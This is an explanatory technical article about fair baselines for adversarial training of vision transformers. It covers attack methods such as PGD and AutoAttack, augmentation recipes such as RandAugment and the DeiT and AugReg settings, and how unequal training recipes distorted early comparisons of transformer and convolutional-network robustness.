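# Fair baselines for adversarial training of vision transformers: data augmentation and training recipes

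## Vision transformers, adversarial training and the role of a baseline

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a trained classifier get it wrong. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defense, trains the classifier on such images with their correct labels. Researchers developed it on convolutional networks, for years the default image classifiers, and later applied it to vision transformers, a newer type. New variants keep appearing, and researchers justify each one by showing that it beats a baseline, which is a training run without the new method.

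The baseline's performance depends on the training recipe, which is all the settings of a run apart from the architecture and the method under test. The recipe covers data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops), regularization, the optimizer, the schedule and the starting weights. Vision transformers depend heavily on these settings because of how they process an image.

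### Patches and missing assumptions

A transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input and was first used on text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) turned an image into such a sequence by cutting it into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, which is 196 at the usual training resolution of 224 × 224 and a patch size of 16. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colors) into one vector. The model adds a learned position vector to each, puts one extra learned vector at the front, and passes the sequence through two kinds of layers that alternate. In a self-attention layer, every patch receives a weighted sum over all the patches, while the other kind of layer processes each patch separately. The model predicts the class from the final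 state of the extra vector.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it combines neighboring pixels first and responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer mostly lacks these built-in assumptions, called inductive bias. Its position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are adjacent, so it has to learn all of this during training.

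Vision transformers can do worse than convolutional networks when training data are limited. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when trained on ImageNet (1.3 million labeled images in 1,000 classes) without strong regularization, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, of comparable size. When they trained on random subsets of an in-house collection of 303 million images, one of their smaller transformers did much worse than a ResNet-50 with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more.

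Few groups have 90 million labeled images, so most rely on regularization and augmentation instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues raised the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) to 0.3 when training from scratch on ImageNet, compared with 0.1 on the large collection. Later recipes relied more on augmentation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that most vision transformers now share a recipe with heavy augmentation, which partly makes up for the missing inductive bias. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, without heavy augmentation, would be a weak baseline for standard training, meaning training with no adversarial examples. The main dispute in the later sections is whether the same holds for adversarial training.

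### Training against the worst case

Standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the expected loss on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective. They replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and minimized the average of that:

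$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y), \qquad \text{with} \quad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is an image from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its label, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under this worst change.

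The set $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than a budget $\varepsilon$ (the "$\ell_\infty$ ball"). On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, or four steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. Perturbations this small are hard to see but are enough to break an undefended model. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, after standard training. Both models classified about 77% of the unmodified test images correctly, but their accuracy fell to 0.0% under attack at 4/255.

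In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a single linear unit to help explain why such small changes do so much damage. If the unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Each shift is tiny, but a 224 × 224 color image has about 150,000 values, so the effects add up.

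From this argument they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step and spends the whole budget on it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

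The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has left the budget back within it. PGD-based adversarial training, which this field treats as the basic version, attacks each batch using the current weights and then takes an ordinary optimizer step on the perturbed images.

PGD is not guaranteed to reach the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find a much higher one. But they used small images (MNIST digits and the ten-class photo set CIFAR-10) and ran each attack until the loss leveled off. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training on ImageNet usually uses very few steps; Bai and colleagues used one. Two training runs can therefore also differ in the strength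 of their attacks.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

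A robust accuracy means very little unless the attack and its budget are named. With the same weights and a budget of 4/255, Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 43.95% against five-step PGD, 40.32% against hundred-step PGD and 35.50% against AutoAttack, a stronger test.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness results to PGD's fixed step size and usual loss function. To address this, they built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model's outputs without using gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers,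 AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for any new defense, but it has since taken on a larger role.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and it uses a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues rerun the evaluation and exclude models that mostly make gradients hard to use, for example through randomness at test time. The leaderboard ranks finished models, so two adjacent entries may differ in method, architecture and training recipe at once.

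Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images that differ from the training data but have not been adversarially perturbed. Three test sets are often used to measure it. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified but difficult photographs, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of objects while keeping their shape. These tests measure average-case performance, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case, and a model can do well on one but not the other.

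Robust overfitting, a peculiarity of adversarial training, affects all robustness figures. Past a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on perturbed training images but raises it on perturbed test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the error on perturbed ImageNet test images at 4/255 rose from 62.7% at the best checkpoint to 85.5% at the end of training.

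### Two aims, two baselines

People use adversarial training for two purposes. One is to make models resist worst-case attacks. The other is to raise accuracy on clean or out-of-distribution data by using adversarial examples as data augmentation.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM loss, which reduced error on both clean and adversarial MNIST digits. Their network's error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network, error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They distinguished this method from ordinary augmentation, which imitates changes likely to appear in the test set. Adversarial perturbations almost never occur naturally, but they expose weaknesses of the particular model. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits.

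The right baseline for a new defense is plain adversarial training with PGD. Standard training is not a useful baseline because its robust accuracy is 0.0%, which any working form of adversarial training beats. A comparison with PGD training shows whether the new method resists attacks better and how much clean accuracy it loses.

A claim that adversarial examples are useful as data augmentation should be tested against standard training, because plain adversarial training is too easy to beat. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, reached 81.7% clean accuracy with standard training and 78.2% when trained only on adversarial examples. A method that scored 80% would beat plain adversarial training but still be worse than standard training.

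Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, adds the clean loss and the adversarial loss together. It also keeps separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images, because they suspected that mixing the two had caused earlier failures. On the large EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, with bigger gains out of distribution, such as 7.0 points on ImageNet-A. Clean gains of less than one point are common in this line of work, and a modest change to the baseline could erase a gain of that size.

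A defense should also be compared with a standard-training reference, at least to measure how much clean accuracy it loses. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) points out that RobustBench supplies no such reference, and compares the clean accuracy of the benchmark's 186 adversarially trained models with several outside references. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 17.9 points below the best standard model on record, 9.5 below the median one and 8.5 below a standard model of the same architecture.

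The last figure is the most informative of the three, but it still does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel took the reference accuracies from papers and model collections, and acknowledges that he did not unify their training recipes. Where the torchvision collection offered two sets of weights for an architecture, he chose the original set over the one from an improved recipe. With the newer weights, the same defenses would presumably have appeared to reduce accuracy more.

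### What goes into a reported gain

In the first paper on FGSM training, the measured benefit of adversarial training already depends on the choice of baseline. Goodfellow and colleagues' best clean error on MNIST with adversarial training was 0.782%, averaged over five runs, against 0.94% for the original network without it. But they had also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and changed the stopping rule. The larger network without adversarial training had an error of 1.14%. The improvement is therefore 0.16 points against the original network and 0.36 against the larger one, and neither comparison separates the effect of the adversarial examples from that of the new stopping rule. Goodfellow and colleagues reported all of this, but a results table with only the best error and the original baseline would have hidden the changes to the network and stopping rule.

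Researchers widely regarded TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust error, as a substantial advance over PGD training. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training ended at 51.4% when run to completion, eight points worse than TRADES, but reached 43.2% when they kept the best checkpoint. The TRADES figure also came from an early checkpoint, and in their reproduction its error rose to 50.6% when training continued. The 43.2% is somewhat optimistic because they chose the checkpoint by its performance on the test set. Even so, little of the advantage remains when both methods can stop early, so most of it came from the stopping point, which is part of the training recipe, rather than from the method.

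With vision transformers, the strength of the baseline can cause the same confusion. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) belongs to the augmentation line of work and adds to the clean loss a second loss on images that carry a shared perturbation, built up during training. Its results table reports the method over two baselines, with the same radius (8/255) and training time. The method adds 1.67 to 1.97 points where the gains imply a baseline of 72.9% clean accuracy, and 0.31 to 0.44 where they imply 79.8%. Both ranges are valid measures of how much the method helps, but the gains over the weaker baseline are more than three times as large.

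The training recipe can also affect robust accuracy more than most methods do. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the standard recipe gave the vision transformer XCiT-S a robust accuracy of 28.70% on ImageNet, well below the 35.51% that Bai and colleagues had obtained from a ResNet-50. A different recipe raised the transformer's robust accuracy by 13.1 points with the architecture unchanged. If someone had introduced a new training loss together with that recipe and compared it with a baseline trained on the old one, the entire gain would have been credited to the loss.

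## How training recipes and RandAugment are set for vision transformers

The standard recipe, which gave XCiT-S low robust accuracy, belongs to a family that began with DeiT ("data-efficient image transformer"). In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) wanted to train a vision transformer on ImageNet alone, without the hundreds of millions of extra images that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used. They kept the architecture and changed the training, mostly by borrowing augmentation and regularization methods from work on convolutional networks. The most elaborate of these methods is RandAugment.

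### Two numbers in place of a search

Designing augmentation by hand means choosing which image operations to use, how often and how strongly. AutoAugment, RandAugment's predecessor, automated these choices with reinforcement learning. It searched for sequences of operations, with a probability and strength for each, in a space of about $10^{32}$ policies. Searching on full-size tasks took too much compute, so AutoAugment searched on a proxy task (a small model with little data) and transferred the best policy it found to the real task.

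Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, showed why this transfer is risky. They trained Wide-ResNets, a type of convolutional network, at several widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the best augmentation strength rose with network width. It also rose with the number of training images, which they call counter-intuitive because small datasets would be expected to need more regularization. They suspect that aggressive distortion drowns out the signal when there are few images. A policy that suits a small model on little data is therefore probably too weak for a large model on the full dataset.

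RandAugment drops the separate search and works as follows:

1. Crop and flip the image as usual.
2. Draw $N$ operations from a list of 14, each with probability 1/14 on every draw.
3. Apply them one after another, all at the same strength $M$.

Five of the operations are geometric: rotation, plus shearing and shifting along each axis. Eight change colors, tones or sharpness: auto-contrast, equalize, solarize (which inverts the bright pixels), posterize (which reduces the number of shades), color, contrast, brightness and sharpness. The last, identity, leaves the image unchanged. With $N = 2$, there are $14^2 = 196$ possible sequences.

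$M$ is set on a linear scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the nominal maximum for each operation. Cubuk and colleagues went beyond this range, trying values up to 30 on CIFAR-10 and finding that 17 worked best for EfficientNet-B5 on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, they tried three values of $N$ and six of $M$, and chose $N = 2$, $M = 9$.

RandAugment, tuned by a grid search over two numbers, matched or beat AutoAugment on ImageNet. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%, the same as AutoAugment, and EfficientNet-B7's from 84.0% to 85.0%, compared with 84.4% for AutoAugment. The list of operations is less carefully chosen than the two numbers. When Cubuk and colleagues added single operations to random subsets of the list on CIFAR-10, rotation raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average and posterize lowered it by 0.3.

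### Why (2, 15) and "rand-m9" are not on the same scale

Papers usually report RandAugment as a pair such as (2, 15), or as a configuration string such as `rand-m9-mstd0.5`. The string comes from timm, a library of image models for PyTorch that many vision transformer papers build on. It is tempting to read "m9" as the second number of the pair, but timm's version differs from the published algorithm in at least four ways:

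- **Probability.** timm applies each drawn operation only half the time. With two draws, an average image gets one operation, and about a quarter of the images get none.
- **Noise.** The part "mstd0.5" makes timm draw a new strength for each operation from a normal distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 0.5.
- **Ceiling.** By default timm cuts off any strength above 10. A user who copies $M = 15$ from a paper therefore gets 10.
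- **Direction.** Some of timm's default operations do not become more severe as the strength rises. A separate switch, "inc", selects versions that do.

A setting of (2, 15) in the original TensorFlow code therefore means two operations on every image at 1.5 times the nominal maximum magnitude, much stronger than anything timm produces by default. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) use such pairs in *How to train your ViT?* and warn that the TensorFlow implementation they ran differs from the one in timm.

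Other libraries also vary. MMPretrain, another PyTorch toolkit, lets users change the maximum of the magnitude scale, and the documentation for NVIDIA's *RandAugment* uses three operations at magnitude 17 as its example. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, also had to fix a bug in the contrast operation when he copied the RandAugment code from Big Vision, the Google codebase in which Steiner and colleagues also released their training code.

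Chou's main finding is that PyTorch and TensorFlow differ in an even more basic part of the recipe, the random crop. PyTorch follows the usual method of drawing the share of the image to keep uniformly between a lower bound and 1. TensorFlow draws the crop's height uniformly, which makes the density of the kept area $A$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$ and produces more small crops. Chou trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S, with both versions and a lower bound of 0.05. Accuracy was 67.35% with the PyTorch crop and 65.55% with the TensorFlow crop after 30 epochs, and 76.92% and 76.25% after 90. After 300 epochs there was no real difference. Two groups could both report "random crop and flip" for a 90-epoch run and still differ by 0.7 points, about the gain reported for many new methods.

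### Mixing, erasing and regularizing

MixUp blends two training images and their labels. With images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ (written as vectors with a 1 for the true class), it draws a mixing weight $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution and trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\, y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha).$$

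The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the images are blended. At $\alpha = 0.2$, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image and so look almost like ordinary photographs, compared with about a quarter at $\alpha = 0.8$.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. With a mask $B$ that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

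$$\tilde{x} = B \odot x_i + (1-B) \odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\, y_j.$$

The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the full image, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the image. The label therefore reflects the area each image occupies. With $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely.

Random Erasing also picks a rectangle, but overwrites it with noise or a constant value and leaves the label unchanged. The Random Erasing value given in a recipe is the probability of applying it to an image.

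The other ingredients act on the network or the labels. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero at each training step. Stochastic depth skips entire layers at random. Each transformer layer adds a correction $f_l(x_l)$ to its input $x_l$, and stochastic depth leaves that correction out with some probability, so the input passes through unchanged. Some recipes use the same probability for all layers, while others raise it with depth and list only the maximum.

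Label smoothing replaces the hard label with a distribution that gives the true class a probability of $1-s$ and divides $s$ equally among the other classes. At the usual $s = 0.1$ with 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9 for the true class and about 0.0001 for each of the others. Papers usually write $s$ as $\varepsilon$, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget, which is also written $\varepsilon$.

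Weight decay needs more care, because papers quote it in two conventions. In AdamW, the optimizer that most vision transformer recipes use, the decay is "decoupled": it acts on the weights directly instead of passing through the gradient and Adam's rescaling. With learning rate $\eta_t$, Adam's step $u_t$ and a quoted weight decay $w$, the common implementation computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t - \eta_t w\, \theta_t.$$

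Each step therefore shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta_t w$ rather than $w$, and the decay weakens as the learning rate falls. Some papers report the product instead, and the paper by Steiner and colleagues uses both conventions. Its main experiments use weight decays of 0.1 and 0.03, which the optimizer multiplies by a learning rate that peaks at 0.001. An appendix lists values between 0.00001 and 0.0003 that already include the learning rate. At the peak learning rate, 0.1 in the first convention is the same as 0.0001 in the second, so someone who copies a value without checking the convention can be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

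### The DeiT recipe

The table compares the DeiT and original ViT-B recipes for training on ImageNet from scratch, as Touvron and colleagues list them.

| Setting | Original ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 300 | 300 |
| Batch size | 4096 | 1024 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.001 (0.0005 × batch size / 512) |
| Learning rate decay | cosine | cosine |
| Warm-up epochs | 3.4 | 5 |
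| Weight decay | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Gradient clipping | yes | no |
| Dropout | 0.1 | none |
| Stochastic depth | none | 0.1 |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Repeated augmentation | no | yes |
| RandAugment (strength / noise) | none | 9 / 0.5 |
| MixUp | none | 0.8 |
| CutMix | none | 1.0 |
| Random Erasing | none | 0.25 |

Repeated augmentation puts several differently augmented copies of the same image into training. DeiT uses three copies, so a nominal epoch covers only a third of the images, and its 300 epochs amount to 100 full passes with three copies of each image.

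This table can still be misread. Touvron and colleagues label the MixUp and CutMix values as probabilities, but their follow-up paper, DeiT III, lists the same 0.8 and 1.0 as values of $\alpha$. The listed weight decays differ by a factor of six, but if both optimizers multiply weight decay by the learning rate, the older recipe shrinks the weights 18 times as much per step at peak learning rate, or 4.5 times as much per epoch, because its larger batches mean a quarter as many steps.

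The new recipe raised accuracy from 77.9% for ViT-B to 83.1% for DeiT-B, with the same architecture and a final resolution of 384 × 384. At the usual resolution of 224 × 224, DeiT-B reached 81.8%.

Touvron and colleagues then removed or replaced ingredients one at a time. Accuracy at 224 × 224 fell from 81.8% to 79.6% without RandAugment or any substitute, and to 81.2% with AutoAugment in its place. Removing both MixUp and CutMix lowered it to 75.8%, and removing repeated augmentation lowered it to 76.5%. When either Random Erasing or stochastic depth was removed, the model barely learned and ended below 5%.

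Touvron and colleagues kept all the other settings fixed in these tests and suggest that the failed runs needed different hyperparameters. The tests therefore measure the effect of removing one part from a recipe tuned around it. The 77-point drop without Random Erasing should not be read as the method's general value, because the original ViT-B trained well without it. The same caution applies to any experiment that switches off one kind of augmentation and adjusts nothing else.

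Their own search was also quite small. They tried three learning rates and three weight decays (0.03, 0.04 and 0.05) and chose the largest of each, so the best setting may lie outside the range, though they report that the original recipe's weight decay of 0.3 hurt convergence. They describe no search over RandAugment's strength. They set it to 9, which is also the value Cubuk and colleagues found best for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, although the two implementations scale strength differently.

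### 28 configurations and three training budgets

Steiner and colleagues carried out a much more systematic search. They call the combination of augmentation and regularization "AugReg", and they trained vision transformers of several sizes, along with some hybrids that contain convolutional layers, under every combination of

- seven augmentation levels,
- two regularization settings: none, or dropout of 0.1 with stochastic depth rising to 0.1,
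- two weight decays: 0.1 or 0.03.

This makes 28 configurations. The augmentation levels combine RandAugment with MixUp:

| Level | none | light1 | light2 | medium1 | medium2 | strong1 | strong2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment N | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RandAugment M | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| MixUp α | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The "none" level still includes random cropping and flipping, so it corresponds to basic augmentation. No level includes CutMix or Random Erasing.

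Steiner and colleagues found that almost every form of augmentation or regularization improved accuracy when they trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They then switched to ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images, and cut training to 30 epochs to keep total compute the same. In this setting, almost every form reduced accuracy, except in the largest models. When they trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k, augmentation helped more of the models again, but it still hurt the smaller ones. Augmentation helped more often than dropout and stochastic depth, which almost always reduced accuracy on ImageNet-21k.

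These results seem to conflict with those of Cubuk and colleagues, who found that a larger dataset called for stronger augmentation. The likely explanation is the number of times the model trains on each image. At fixed compute, a dataset ten times larger gets a tenth as many passes, and a model has less chance to memorize an image in 30 passes than in 300.

Chou's experiments, which vary the length of training on a fixed dataset, support this reading. With the PyTorch crop, the best lower bound on the kept area was 0.25 (the mildest he tried) for 30 epochs and 0.025 (the most aggressive) for 300. Using the most aggressive bound for 30 epochs lowered the score by 2.6 points, and using the mildest for 300 lowered it by 0.9. Chou suggests, without testing it, that augmentation may delay memorization and work best when the delay lasts until about the end of training. The right strength of augmentation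 for a vision transformer depends on the model's size and the length of training, so a recipe tuned for 300 epochs may be too strong for 30 or 100.

The best-known claim from the AugReg study is that well-chosen augmentation and regularization can improve a model about as much as ten times more data. The claim is based on the finding that the best models trained on ImageNet were about as accurate as the same architectures trained on ImageNet-21k without AugReg, and needed roughly the same compute. But this equivalence was for accuracy on ImageNet. When Steiner and colleagues transferred their models to 19 other tasks, those pretrained on more data were clearly better at equal compute, a difference that had hardly shown up in the ImageNet scores.

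Even with heavier augmentation, ViT-L did worse on ImageNet than the much smaller ViT-B. With the best configuration for each size, ViT-L reached 75.72% and ViT-B reached 79.84%.

### Three operations instead of fourteen

By 2022, RandAugment was the usual choice for vision transformers, although its designers had tested it only on convolutional networks. Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022), in *DeiT III*, questioned carrying it over to transformers and proposed a much simpler scheme called 3-Augment. For each image, it picks one of three operations with equal probability: conversion to grayscale, solarization or Gaussian blur. It also applies color jitter and horizontal flipping. They compared it with RandAugment while keeping the rest of the new recipe the same, including a schedule of 400 epochs.

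| Model | RandAugment: ImageNet / V2 | 3-Augment: ImageNet / V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.7 / 69.3 | 80.4 / 69.7 |
| ViT-B | 82.7 / 72.2 | 83.1 / 72.6 |
| ViT-L | 84.0 / 73.8 | 84.2 / 74.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5 / 67.6 | 79.4 / 67.8 |

V2 is a second ImageNet test set of 10,000 newly collected photographs. 3-Augment did better than RandAugment on ViT-B and ViT-L, but slightly worse on ViT-S on the main test set. The standard deviation between runs was around 0.1 points for ViT-B on the main test set and about 0.2 on V2, so the 0.4-point gain for ViT-B is probably real, while the 0.2-point gain for ViT-L is less certain. Perhaps the more useful finding is that 3-Augment uses eleven fewer operations with almost no loss of accuracy.

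Other changes in DeiT III mattered more. Replacing cross-entropy loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, raised ViT-B from 80.9% to 82.2% with RandAugment still in place. The recipe also drops Random Erasing and label smoothing on ImageNet and uses a different optimizer, LAMB. It still augments heavily, with MixUp at 0.8 and CutMix at 1.0, although it is best known for simplifying augmentation.

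Recipes can also change when other papers copy them. In its overview of earlier work, the DeiT III paper lists a weight decay of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.003 for Steiner and colleagues, who themselves report a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.03 and a peak learning rate of 0.001.

A baseline trained with an older recipe can understate how accurate an architecture can be. In *Vision-LSTM* (2024), a tiny vision transformer retrained with the DeiT III recipe was 2.7 points more accurate than an older DeiT baseline of the same size. Comparing a new architecture with the older baseline instead of the retrained one would have added 2.7 points to its apparent advantage.

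Judging by a handful of recent papers, DeiT III has not replaced the older ingredients. *Procedural Core* (2026) describes a 300-epoch protocol for ViT-B with RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing as standard. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) uses MixUp and CutMix at DeiT's values of 0.8 and 1.0, with stochastic depth and label smoothing both at 0.1. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses RandAugment and Random Erasing but omits stochastic depth, because random skipping would complicate the comparison between its two architectures.

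*TreemapMix* (2026), which introduces a new way of mixing images, bases its baselines on timm's recipes, shortened to 110 epochs with a new learning rate and without repeated augmentation. All methods share the remaining regularization settings. The paper is unusually open about what this setup means. It states that the setup isolates the effect of augmentation and loss but does not claim that the recipe is optimal for each baseline.

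### What the searches measured

The studies behind these recipes all chose settings by accuracy on unmodified images, not by accuracy under attack. Cubuk and colleagues chose $N$ and $M$ by validation accuracy and listed the effect of RandAugment on robustness among their open questions. Touvron and colleagues judged each ingredient of DeiT by ImageNet accuracy. The AugReg study used accuracy on a held-out 1% of the training images. DeiT III also checked for overfitting on ImageNet-V2 and a relabeled version of the ImageNet test set, both of which consist of ordinary photographs.

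Researchers who study robustness often reuse these recipes unchanged. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a study of robustness to image corruptions, trains its vision transformer with the DeiT protocol. This is reasonable for comparison with other models trained the same way, but the protocol may not be good for robustness.

The standard recipe was tuned only for clean accuracy under standard training. It is a strong baseline there, because removing its main parts lowers accuracy by several points. Adversarial training changes the images, the loss and usually the number of epochs a group can run. Even in standard training, the best augmentation strength depended on the number of epochs. None of these searches tested whether the recipe also suits adversarial training.

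## How unequal recipes distorted comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks

The question of fair recipes first came up in a dispute over whether vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, which several groups investigated in 2021. The quickest way to test this was to attack models that other researchers had released, but those models differed in size, training data and recipe as well as in architecture.

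### Early evidence for transformers

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on public models that had received only standard training. They used pixel values from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255, the transformer ViT-S had a robust accuracy of 48.1%, and the convolutional networks had between 6.1% and 21.6%. At 0.01, still below 4/255, every model fell to about 0%.

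They attributed the gap to the kind of pattern each architecture relies on. When they kept only the fine-grained, high-frequency part of each PGD perturbation, ViT-B classified 33.4% of the images correctly at 0.01, compared with 3.3% for a ResNet with 25 million parameters. With only the coarse part, the figures were 55.8% and 59.0%.

Training also made a large difference in the same experiments. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a robust accuracy of 39.8% at the smallest budget. The same architecture reached 59.8% when trained on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimization method that looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Swin-S, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, had only 7.9%, compared with 16.7% for VGG16, a much older convolutional network.

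In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) claimed more cautiously that vision transformers are at least as robust as ResNets when pretrained on enough data. They let attacks change each pixel by at most one gray level (1/255) and did no adversarial training either. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the transformers withstood PGD better than ResNets of the same size but did worse on corrupted images. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the transformers still withstood PGD better, but the ResNets withstood FGSM better.

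Bai and colleagues argued that neither study supported a conclusion about architecture, because both by default compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with about 86 million, and because training data, epochs and augmentation also differed. The complaint about size is not quite fair to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, whose ResNets ranged from 23 to 965 million parameters, but the complaint about recipes is stronger. In Shao and colleagues' results, a DeiT-S that had also learned from a teacher network beat a ResNet of similar size by about 30 points at a budget of 0.001. When Bai and colleagues trained their own DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for the same number of epochs and to the same clean accuracy, the gap at that budget was 4.3 points (22.1% and 17.8%). These two gaps are only roughly comparable because the models and test images differed, but most of the original gap seems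 to have come from training.

### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

For their main comparison, Bai and colleagues adversarially trained two models of similar size, DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (about 25 million), for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255. Much of the recipe still differed between the models, although they call the setup unified. They trained ResNet-50 using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularization except weight decay. For DeiT-S, they used AdamW, a cosine schedule, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. They had already dropped Random Erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation from the DeiT recipe to avoid over-regularizing such a short run.

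This setup worked for ResNet-50, but training collapsed for DeiT-S, which ended with a robust accuracy of about 4% against five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues concluded that heavy augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard to learn. They therefore started with weak augmentation and strengthened it over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's magnitude from 1 to 9. With this change, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

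The model learned during the other 90 epochs, when it trained on fully augmented, adversarially perturbed images. Heavy augmentation was therefore too much for DeiT-S only at the start of training. The experiment does not show whether gradually increasing something else, such as the perturbation budget, would have worked as well.

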